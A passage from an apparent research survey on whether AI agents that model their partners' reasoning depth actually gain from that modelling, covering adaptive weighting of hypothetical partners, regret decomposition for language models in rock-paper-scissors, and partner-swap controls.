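The adaptive agent predicts the moves of three hypothetical partners, at depths 0, 1 and 2, and compares them with the real partner's moves. In one version, each wrong prediction multiplies that hypothetical partner's weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If only the depth-1 prediction is wrong in the first round, the weights become 42%, 16% and 42%. The agent then picks one of the three at random according to these weights and replies to its predicted move. This version averaged 70 to 73 points with partners of fixed depth. A version that always replied to the most accurate hypothetical partner's predicted move scored 70 to 75, but two copies of it scored 0 together. The copies had the same history and rule, so they kept making the same choice,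 whereas the random picks in the other version could break the deadlock.

Depth 0 and depth 2 both received a weight of 42% because players at these depths make the same move in this game. The agent can therefore learn whether its partner tends to switch or stay, but not how deeply it reasons. Depth mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the agents' choices more random, but they made both changes at once, so the effects can't be separated. In Overcooked with varied partners, the two adaptive versions averaged 48.1 and 49.2 steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that makes no estimate of depth averaged 49.1, so the agents that were modelling their partners could not be identified by speed alone.

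### A better model of the partner or a better policy

An agent may earn more because it understands its partner better or because it has become a better player with anyone. Riemer and colleagues' imaginary player helps to separate these explanations by dividing regret into two parts:

actual regret = regret of the best reply to its predictions + cost of not making that reply.

For Mixtral in rock, paper, scissors, this is 0.54 = 0.05 + 0.49, so better predictions could hardly have helped. If training reduced the 0.49 but not the 0.05, Mixtral would have a better policy but no better model of its partner. For the DeepSeek model, it is 0.07 = 0.54 − 0.47. The negative term means its play relied on something missing from its stated predictions, which could be a habit of repeating winning moves or knowledge of the partner that the question did not elicit.

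Another control keeps the available skills the same and changes only how the agent uses information about its partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* does this in a game where Alice signals a number from 1 to 4 and Bob has to work out her code. One version of Bob picks a trained strategy at random, and another picks the one that best fits what it infers about Alice. The second version scored higher, which is good evidence that the inference helped. The paper also compares this version with a single strategy trained for every Alice, but that comparison is less clear because the strategies differ as well.

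The most direct control is to swap the partner information while the agent is playing. A poker agent would receive its notes about one opponent under another opponent's name, and ToM2Vec would receive vectors from a different partner in the same kitchen. Rabinowitz and colleagues did something similar when they gave ToMnet another agent's character summary, but they measured its predictions, not its reward. The agent's gains should disappear after the swap if they come from modelling its partner, and remain if they come from a better policy. Meaningless notes or random vectors would again serve as a control. The two partners must also require different behaviour from the agent. Swapping the notes on two cooks who both prepare food quickly and serve it slowly would change nothing, however well the agent understood them.
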